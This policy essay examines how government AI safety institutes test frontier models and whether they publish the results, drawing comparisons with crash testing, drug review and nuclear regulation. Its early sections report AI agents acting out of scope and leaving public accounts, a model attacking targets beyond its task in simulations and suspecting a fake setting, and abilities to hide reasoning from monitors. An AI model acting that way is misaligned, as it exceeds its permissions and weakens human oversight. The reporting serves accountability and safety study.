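Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The difference is large, but the 43 runs were not independent trials, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity. The institute could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

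UK AISI published much more about the incident than it needed to, including a 35-page technical report. It did so even though the report embarrassed an institute whose job is to test dangerous models safely, and named products from two companies whose cooperation it needs. It could not have kept the incident entirely private, because the agents had left traces in public and the institute had to warn GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and the people affected. Anthropic and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents of their own a few days earlier, as Out-Law News noted, which made it riskier to stay silent and easier to admit what had happened. UK AISI also said it planned to have METR review the incident independently, and in October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

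### What reaches the developers' system cards

The incident soon led UK AISI to build a new evaluation based on cases in which agents had tried to plant malicious code in real software projects. The institute ran it on another model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The first results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Its written reasoning frequently mentioned that the setting might be fake. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would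 be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use. UK AISI was still investigating this when the card came out. A separate test found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

The system card also has results on how easily people could supervise Astra by reading its reasoning. UK AISI found that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. UK AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitoring, and said its analysis lacked depth because testing time was limited.

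OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing all this, along with the institute's caveats. It admits in the card's opening summary that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which its own tests had also found. But developers don't cite every government tester. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI has been better at the work. That may be right, but CAISI could have found weaknesses that the companies chose not to mention or that the government wanted to keep private.

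The Astra card's opening summary also describes the model as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that it more reliably does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI based that claim on its own tests. The card's section on UK AISI's simulated attacks gives no figures for earlier OpenAI models, so readers could not check whether those results agreed. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra had carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, and UK AISI may not have finished its comparison by release day. But for the first 25 days Astra was on sale, customers had only OpenAI's account of UK AISI's tests, which did not include the comparison.

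## The laws, budgets and orders that govern AI institutes' publications

No law required UK AISI to publish its comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so it did not miss a deadline by taking 25 days. The US centre has no duty to publish either, and since June 2026 the White House has also been telling it what to withhold.

### Agreements with five developers

The US centre gets closed models through voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

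The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. They evidently did not forbid publishing results, since the British and American institutes published two joint reports in 2024. NIST described the purposes of the 2026 agreements as sharing information, improving products voluntarily and keeping the government informed about AI, and did not mention informing the public. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Later in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, Transformer reported.

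### A classified test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

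NIST has only a consulting role in this, and the order does not mention CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did.

The order leaves little room for public results. Officials may share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the government's access to models is subject to nondisclosure requirements, and no clause requires publication. The order also creates no rights that a private party can enforce in court. Public Citizen won its case over tyre grades because Congress had ordered the grades, and it would have no such argument here. However, the classified process covers only hacking, so the order does not stop CAISI from publishing results on biology or safeguards if its supervisors allow it.

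The same section says it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The wider relationship between developers and the government is not entirely voluntary, though. By early July the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A developer that declines to submit its next model for testing has to consider that it might face similar restrictions. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, and CAISI's findings had little influence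 on it.

### What stopped in June, and what didn't

The Journal reported on 9 June that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies.

The reported reason was a growing worry that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The White House said very little about why one part of the government had to stop publishing. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

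In his letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, Budd (2026) linked the halt to the new classified benchmarks. The senator supported the NSA's involvement but wanted CAISI to work alongside it. He wrote that CAISI's published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He asked for publication only "to the extent possible". His office made the request more bluntly four days later in a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

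The centre's publications from those months do not look like those of an agency that had stopped publishing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its study of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its study of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their study of Kimi K3 |
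| 17 September | CAISI publishes its study of GLM-5.3 |
| October | The centre, the NSA and CISA publish guidance on AI incidents |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | The centre publishes a draft guide to one kind of evaluation |

The September date comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post that cites CAISI's findings. CAISI published studies of Chinese models faster after the reported halt than before it. It released three in the two months from mid-July, after taking seven months to release the previous three.

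The halt may never have applied to Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it within weeks. The first seems more likely, given the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish on Chinese models. CAISI had published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024, so the halt changed very little of what readers were getting. It may have prevented planned reports, and it certainly made it harder for staff to propose new ones.

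CAISI still named several American models for comparison in its July report on GLM-5.2. Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 assessment by UK AISI and CAISI referred to the leading American systems only as a group. The reason may be caution, or just that the preliminary report was brief.

The Associated Press overstated the case in November, but the assessments do seem to have stopped after September. NIST's list of the centre's news includes no study of a particular model between the GLM-5.3 report and late November, though it does include work on methods. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026) announced a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using a model. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A guide like this helps other testers but gives buyers no information about any product.

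### Closer to the White House

The centre had no settled director for most of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a replacement within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head, and in November the centre still had no permanent director.

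In October The Information reported, according to Reuters, that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, according to ABC News.

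Critics quoted in that report fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the White House could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The second argument has some merit, because CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little when the government blocked Anthropic's models. If the president's advisers knew and consulted the testers, they might at least read the results before the next decision.

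Influence inside the government does not guarantee that the centre can publish. The planned transfer would put senior staff under Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing. A White House adviser also has to defend the administration's decisions, so a test result that makes one of them look bad would be more awkward for him than for a measurement agency.

### The framework that stayed secret

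The executive order called for a framework setting out how developers would volunteer their models. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measurements the framework used or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

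By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which Irving Kirsch had used to get his antidepressant data. The two sides reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

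This secrecy goes further than withholding scores, because the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good or whether a participating developer has agreed to anything demanding.

The administration has since added another voluntary scheme, a safety pact under which Trump asked leading AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". He did not say how the government would check on them. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six developers are involved and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards.

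The centre's October guidance encourages more openness. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The ninth is to notify the government and the tenth is to share information publicly. UK AISI had done much the same after its July incident.

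### What American law lets an agency withhold

Even if the White House lifted every restriction, secrecy laws that protect companies would still limit what the centre can publish. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets or other confidential business data without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the job, so a NIST scientist who is unsure whether a result is confidential has a reason to leave it out.

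The fourth exemption in the Freedom of Information Act lets an agency refuse a request for trade secrets, or for confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act can still forbid a release, and a company that expects one can sue to stop it.

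The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about how much individual shops earned from food stamps. Lower courts had usually asked whether disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The justices ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An unreleased model that an AI developer hands over under a nondisclosure agreement fits that description very well.

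The model and its documentation are therefore easy to protect. A score is harder to protect because the government produced it. Suppose CAISI gives a closed model 200 hacking tasks and the model completes 90. The company never submitted the 45% score, so CAISI did not obtain it from the company in the ordinary sense. The exemption could still apply if publishing the score revealed something the company had submitted, such as the existence of an unannounced model. Once the company releases the model, its existence is no longer a reason to withhold the score.

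Companies can close this gap through federal research law. If a company signs a cooperative research and development agreement with a federal laboratory, the laboratory's director may keep results of the joint work secret for up to five years, provided they would have counted as confidential had they come from the company. These results can include data that government staff generated. Five years is a reasonable time to develop an industrial process, but most AI models stay on the market for a much shorter period.

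The centre has an agreement of this type with OpenMined, a non-profit group. The centre's spokesperson called its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. The statute uses a different term, so the five-year rule may not apply to them. The two sides to a memorandum decide what it says about secrecy.

A company can also waive its protection, as face recognition developers do when they accept NIST's terms. The centre could ask for a similar clause in its AI agreements. Developers might refuse, since they would be giving up more than a face recognition company does, and the centre cannot require them to agree. A company's consent would not allow the centre to publish anything the government had classified.

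### A law that makes an agency wait

Congress has sometimes gone beyond protecting trade secrets and slowed the publication of safety information. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys, furniture and other household goods. Before the commission releases information that would let the public identify a product's maker, it normally has to give the maker a summary, at least 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and fair. If the maker objects and the commission decides to release the information anyway, it must notify the maker again, and the maker can ask a court to block the release.

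The commission can shorten the wait if it finds that public health and safety require it. It faces tighter limits on the hazard reports that companies must file. It generally cannot release these unless the company agrees, or the commission has taken formal action or found that public health and safety require the release.

The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, shows the harm this can do. In May 2018 the commission warned parents about infant deaths in inclined sleepers without naming a brand. The following year Consumer Reports linked deaths to the Rock 'n Play, using data that the commission had released by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers in April 2019.

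Makers have a fair case for some notice before an agency publishes. An agency that wrongly names a product can ruin a small company, and a correction rarely gets as much attention as the accusation. But a fixed wait could make AI test results come too late. CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 results seven days after the model came out and four days before its planned release for download. Under a rule like section 6(b), even if the institutes had sent Moonshot a summary on the first day, they could not have published until 31 July, when anyone could already have downloaded the model.

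### Ten million dollars or fifteen

The US centre is small whichever figure one uses, but the published figures differ. The Associated Press gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer gives it about $15 million, and UK AISI almost six times as much. The difference is a loan:

| | Associated Press | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Congress | $10 million | $10 million |
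| Half of a two-year, $10 million loan | not counted | $5 million |
| US centre's total for the year | $10 million | about $15 million |
| UK AISI's budget, as a multiple | about 8 | almost 6 |
| UK AISI's budget that this implies | about $80 million | just under $90 million |

The loan comes from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. Both accounts therefore imply roughly the same British budget. The higher American figure better reflects what the centre can spend this year, while the lower one shows more accurately what it can count on. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

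Money limits how many models the centre can test and how thoroughly, but it does not explain why finished work stays private. NHTSA ran its crash ratings in 2020 with less money than the centre now gets from Congress, and the centre's staff had already written detailed reports on several models with this budget.

The centre's source of funding also affects its independence. Congress, rather than developers, pays for it, so it avoids the fee negotiations that the FDA has with drug companies. But it still depends on developers for access, and the administration can move its staff or replace its director. Funding from Congress offers limited protection when the law doesn't say what the centre must do with the money.

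### Britain publishes without a duty

UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than its American counterpart. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. The government now says it will legislate "wherever necessary", which is a much weaker commitment.

The institute's publications therefore depend on its agreements with developers and on what ministers will tolerate. Britain's Freedom of Information Act lets people request the institute's records but doesn't require it to publish its tests. Officials can withhold information that a company gave them in confidence. They can also withhold material that would damage commercial interests or national security if the harm outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

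UK AISI has kept publishing despite its closeness to the head of government. Transformer notes that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI, and that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It has published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name, and an unflattering account of its own security failure. The American centre's move towards the White House therefore need not end its publications. But the British publications depend on ministers who have chosen not to interfere, and their successors could stop the reports without changing any law.

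### The EU can demand a model

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents do not settle this, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to test it. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

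The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only four months ago, on 2 August 2026. They would let the office test a closed model without the developer's voluntary cooperation, much as the FDA can require trial data before it approves a drug.

The Act is far weaker on publication. It requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but not its evaluation results. Developers of those models must test them and report serious incidents to the AI Office, and most of that material stays with officials. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code.

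Researchers could request AI Office evaluations under the EU's general access-to-documents law, which the drug companies PTC and MSD went to court over. But that law also allows refusals to protect the purpose of investigations, and an AI Office evaluation may well be part of one. The AI Act has no equivalent of the rule that requires the EMA to publish its assessment reports.

### What California and New York require from developers

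Two American states have put the duty to publish on companies instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report must give the results and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet this requirement with a system card, so the law now requires some of what they used to publish by choice.

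Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

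New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law creates a state laboratory to test models, so officials who suspect a developer's report is false will need a whistleblower, an incident or someone else's test results to show it.

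## Whether publishing dangerous-capability results helps attackers

California lets developers redact anything from their reports that would endanger public safety, and a similar worry was reportedly a reason for the June order to CAISI to stop publishing. The strongest objection to comparing AI tests with crash tests is that a report on how well a model hacks might help a hacker, whereas nobody can use a car's star rating to cause a crash.

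The objection needs three premises. The report has to reveal something that attackers didn't know, they have to be able to use it, and the harm they do has to exceed the benefit to everyone else. The harm side can be written as a rough sum:

expected harm = chance that the result is news to attackers × chance that they can use it × damage if they do

If either chance is close to zero, the expected harm is small unless the damage would be enormous. Both chances depend on how people can access the model.

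### Who learns something, and who can use it

Outsiders can learn something new from a test report published before a closed model's release, because they have no other way to find out what the model can do. They can't use the model either, unless they steal it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some US intelligence officials feared China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption. Waiting to publish until the model is on sale removes much of the risk, and the British and American institutes did wait with o1 in 2024.

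Attackers can reach a closed model once it is on sale, but by then the developer has usually advertised what it can do. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Attackers who had read both statements would learn little more from a UK AISI score. A working method for getting past Astra's refusals would help them more, but the developer can fix that kind of weakness if the institute reports it privately before publishing.

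Anyone can test an open-weight model, so a government report on one gives attackers little that they couldn't find out for themselves. It may save them some time. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused attack-building tasks that had no openly malicious wording, which hints at how to phrase a request. Defenders get more from the same report, since attackers can strip out the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the model or be counted on to repair copies that people have already downloaded.

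The first two premises therefore tend to conflict, because attackers with the easiest access have the least to learn. The objection is much stronger for findings that are useful without the model, such as attack code or a mathematical weakness in encryption. Biology is also a harder case than hacking. A software company can fix its product after a warning, but there is no equivalent fix for the human body, so a description of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could remain harmful for decades.

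### Releasing some of a result

An institute doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can stop at any of several levels of detail:

| What the institute releases | What an attacker might gain | What everyone else gains |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it tested a named model | Almost nothing | Knowledge of which models someone has checked |
| An overall verdict | A hint about which model to steal or misuse | A warning to prepare |
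| Scores | Help in choosing between models | A comparison between products and over time |
| Task descriptions | Ideas for attacks | A way to judge whether the test is any good |
| Full transcripts | Methods to copy, including prompts that defeat refusals | A way to catch cheating and testers' mistakes |

The danger increases most in the last two rows. Buyers and legislators mostly need the first three, and UK AISI's 2026 reports on named models gave scores and outlines of the tasks without explaining how to carry out an attack. But withholding transcripts prevents outsiders from checking for cheating themselves. UK AISI found models cheating when it searched the transcripts, and outsiders have to trust that it searched properly.

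### An announcement that named no algorithm

A week of announcements about cryptography, which ended on 5 December 2026, showed how partial release works when the finding really is dangerous.

Anthropic had already published AI-discovered attacks in detail when they did not threaten any system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November the company published findings about lattice-based cryptography, one of the foundations of the post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack described there would need a quantum computer of "astronomical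 proportions" to threaten today's systems.

Two days later the NSA warned that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries to it that affected cryptography in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

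On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the US government first. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

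The public had received little more than a verdict, but that was enough to act on, because an engineer can replace an algorithm without knowing how to break it. Eight large technology companies backed the NSA's call, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The missing details also left an "information vacuum" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*), which people online filled with fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. The companies' statement ruled out any effect on NIST's post-quantum standards and any link to the lattice papers. The NSA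 could have prevented some of the trouble by including those facts in its first warning, and they would have given attackers very little help.

Outsiders also can't check the discovery. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers with a complete attack, like the one on HAWK, can share the code so that anyone can confirm it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results may need experts to examine them. For this discovery, the public has only official assurances, and the British confirmation may not be independent because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner.

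### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers have long handled dangerous findings through a routine called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report.

Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first half of this routine, but their statement gives no date for releasing the methods. They have a reasonable excuse, because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes far longer than repairing one program. The deadline in the NCSC's timetable is the end of 2030 even for the highest-priority systems.

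Secrecy probably won't last that long, though. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She has a stake in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view. Some of that time has also already passed. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer.

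The routine suits some AI test results better than others. A way around a model's refusals resembles a software flaw, because the developer can fix it before the institute publishes. A general ability to hack is harder to handle this way, because the fixes have to be made in everyone else's software, and the people who make them need to hear about the ability early.

### How the nuclear regulator reports on security

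The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to decide what to publish about weaknesses that could help someone attack a reactor. Its inspectors examine access controls and cybersecurity, among other things, and it stages mock attacks to test each plant's guards.

The law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year in classified and unclassified form. For 2025, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 162 inspections and 64 findings, 57 of them green, meaning very low significance. Defenders performed effectively in 30 of 33 mock attacks, marginally in one and ineffectively in two. The details of each finding are in a separate enclosure that the public can't see, although the NRC told Congress that nothing from that year was classified.

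Readers can also look up whether a particular plant has a security finding worse than green. Under the NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, the public gets the cover letter of a security inspection but not the details of the findings. For safety matters, the NRC shows the full range of colours, from green through white and yellow to red.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once published colour ratings for plant security too. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that NRC staff twice judged these ratings harmless, the second time after the attacks of September 2001 (UCS 2008). The commissioners still removed them in August 2004 without a public explanation. The group can only guess at the reason, but suspects that the commissioners feared bad press from mock attacks that were about to resume. Its better argument is that removing the ratings protected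 poor performers, because Wall Street analysts had sometimes lowered their projections for companies whose ratings got worse, which put pressure on plant owners.

That October, *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004) set out the NRC staff's proposed framework for deciding what to withhold. Staff would consider the threat, the possible consequences and whether the information was available elsewhere, which are close to the three premises of the AI objection. Withholding information already in a textbook or on a website could reduce openness "without obstructing an adversary". Reyes also warned that strict controls could make plants less safe if plant staff shared less information. The commissioners approved the framework in November (Vietti-Cook, 2004, *Staff Requirements*).

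The framework is sensible, but the commissioners had already made it easier to justify secrecy. In 2002 the NRC withheld information that would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit". From May 2004 it withheld information that a terrorist could reasonably be expected to find useful. A skilled attacker could find some use for almost any technical document or AI test result.

The NRC then extended secrecy to documents that didn't need it. *Senseless Deprivation* (Lochbaum, 2014) describes how the agency hid plant owners' filings on fire protection for nearly a decade, though its own policy had said such filings need not be treated as sensitive. In 2008 it publicly approved changes to the fire rules for the Oconee plant in South Carolina but hid the document in which the owner had requested them. After Lochbaum, who worked for UCS, filed freedom-of-information requests, the NRC released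 hundreds of the documents in October 2014, and he found no redactions in them.

Letting companies decide what to publish also produced inconsistent results. In 2007 the NRC asked plant owners five questions about whether their guards were staying alert. Exelon made all its answers public, while the Tennessee Valley Authority released nothing, not even its covering letter. UCS pointed out that they could hardly both be right about what was sensitive. AI developers make similar choices when they decide which government findings to include in a system card.

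An AI institute could copy the NRC's two-part report fairly easily, but it would have more trouble getting the powers that make the secrecy tolerable. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, so it can act on a bad finding even if the public never sees the details. UK AISI and the US centre have no such power, so if they keep a bad result secret, nobody who knows about it may be able to act on it.

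### Tests that end up in training data

Publication can also spoil the test itself. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and a model may memorise test questions that appear there with their answers. If it gets every leaked question right, then

measured score = leaked share + (1 − leaked share) × true score

Suppose 50 of a test's 200 questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but can solve only 40% of such questions without the leak. It will score 25% + 75% × 40%, or 55%. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of refusals, a leak can make the model look safer than it is, because a model trained to refuse the published requests may still answer the same requests in different words.

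The usual way to prevent leaks is to keep the test set secret, as NIST does with its face images, and publish only the scores. This is harder with closed AI models, because an institute that tests a model through the developer's service has to send its questions to the developer and rely on an agreement that the company won't keep them. Testers can check for leaks by publishing half the questions and keeping the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published half, it has probably seen those questions before. Leakage is therefore a reason to withhold questions, and perhaps transcripts, but not scores.

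### The case against classified benchmarks

The classified process under Executive Order 14409 goes much further than sealing questions. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, grants that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But it also shuts out many of the security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure, who have to defend against those attacks.

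Hickok also objects that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give congressional auditors a role. The nuclear example strengthens this objection, because Congress demanded an unclassified report on how well guards defend reactors, even though a successful attack could cause a meltdown. It is hard to see why a summary of AI hacking tests would be too dangerous.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that outside experts cannot catch errors. Reviewers with security clearances could check the results without making them public. In 2008, the Union of Concerned Scientists suggested a similar arrangement for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a panel would compare the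 public and nonpublic reports and say whether the public one was fair.

The NSA has a strong claim to do the testing, since few other agencies could handle a discovery like the one in cryptography. But its reviews seem to go beyond testing. VandeHei, who broadly approves of the government's handling of the encryption problem, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Keeping those decisions secret hides the government's standards and reasons as well as attack methods. A developer can't tell whether a rival was held to the same standard, and customers can't tell whether officials blocked a model for its hacking ability or for some other reason. The government could publish its verdict on each model at release without revealing any test questions, much as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra had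 crossed the company's "critical" threshold.

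## Proposals for public testing of frontier AI, and which features carry over

The older testing programmes and the AI institutes differ in how they get products, choose tests, publish results and pay for the work:

| Programme | Access | Method | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash ratings | Buys cars from dealers | Own tests | Legal duty | Taxpayers |
| FDA drug reviews | Companies must submit data | Company trials, FDA re-analysis | Legal duty, 30 days after approval | Mostly company fees |
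| NIST face recognition | Developers volunteer software | Own tests | Promised in entry agreement | Taxpayers |
| UK AISI | Downloads or developer consent | Own tests | Optional | Taxpayers |
| US AI centre | Downloads or developer consent | Own tests | Optional, subject to White House orders | Taxpayers |

UK AISI most resembles NIST's face recognition programme, except that face recognition developers give up control over publication before NIST runs their software. Features of the other programmes are harder to copy because frontier models change often, testers have no agreed measure of the harm these models could do, and no American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

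### Buying access like any customer

An AI institute could buy a customer account for a closed model. Tests through that account would show how well the safeguards work for ordinary users, which tests of a version with the safeguards removed can't.

AI companies' terms of service can restrict testing, whereas car dealers don't make buyers agree not to crash-test their cars. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use prohibited customers from bypassing its safety measures, which a tester looking for jailbreaks has to do. Google Cloud's terms have allowed customers to publish benchmark results only if they include enough information for others to repeat the test and let Google benchmark their own products in return. An institute that keeps its test questions secret could not meet the first condition.

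*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers' terms of service, and the risk of losing an account, discouraged good-faith safety research, and called on developers to promise not to punish such research. A government can also negotiate its own contract with a developer, and a legislature could make clauses against good-faith safety testing unenforceable.

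Contracts are probably easier to fix than the problem of a product that can change. The car NHTSA buys doesn't change after purchase, but a developer can change a closed model without renaming it, as happened with Mythos Preview. The developer also sees every request from the institute's account and could treat that account differently, much as VW's software changed a car's emissions controls when it detected a test. Using anonymous accounts would make it harder to single out the institute.

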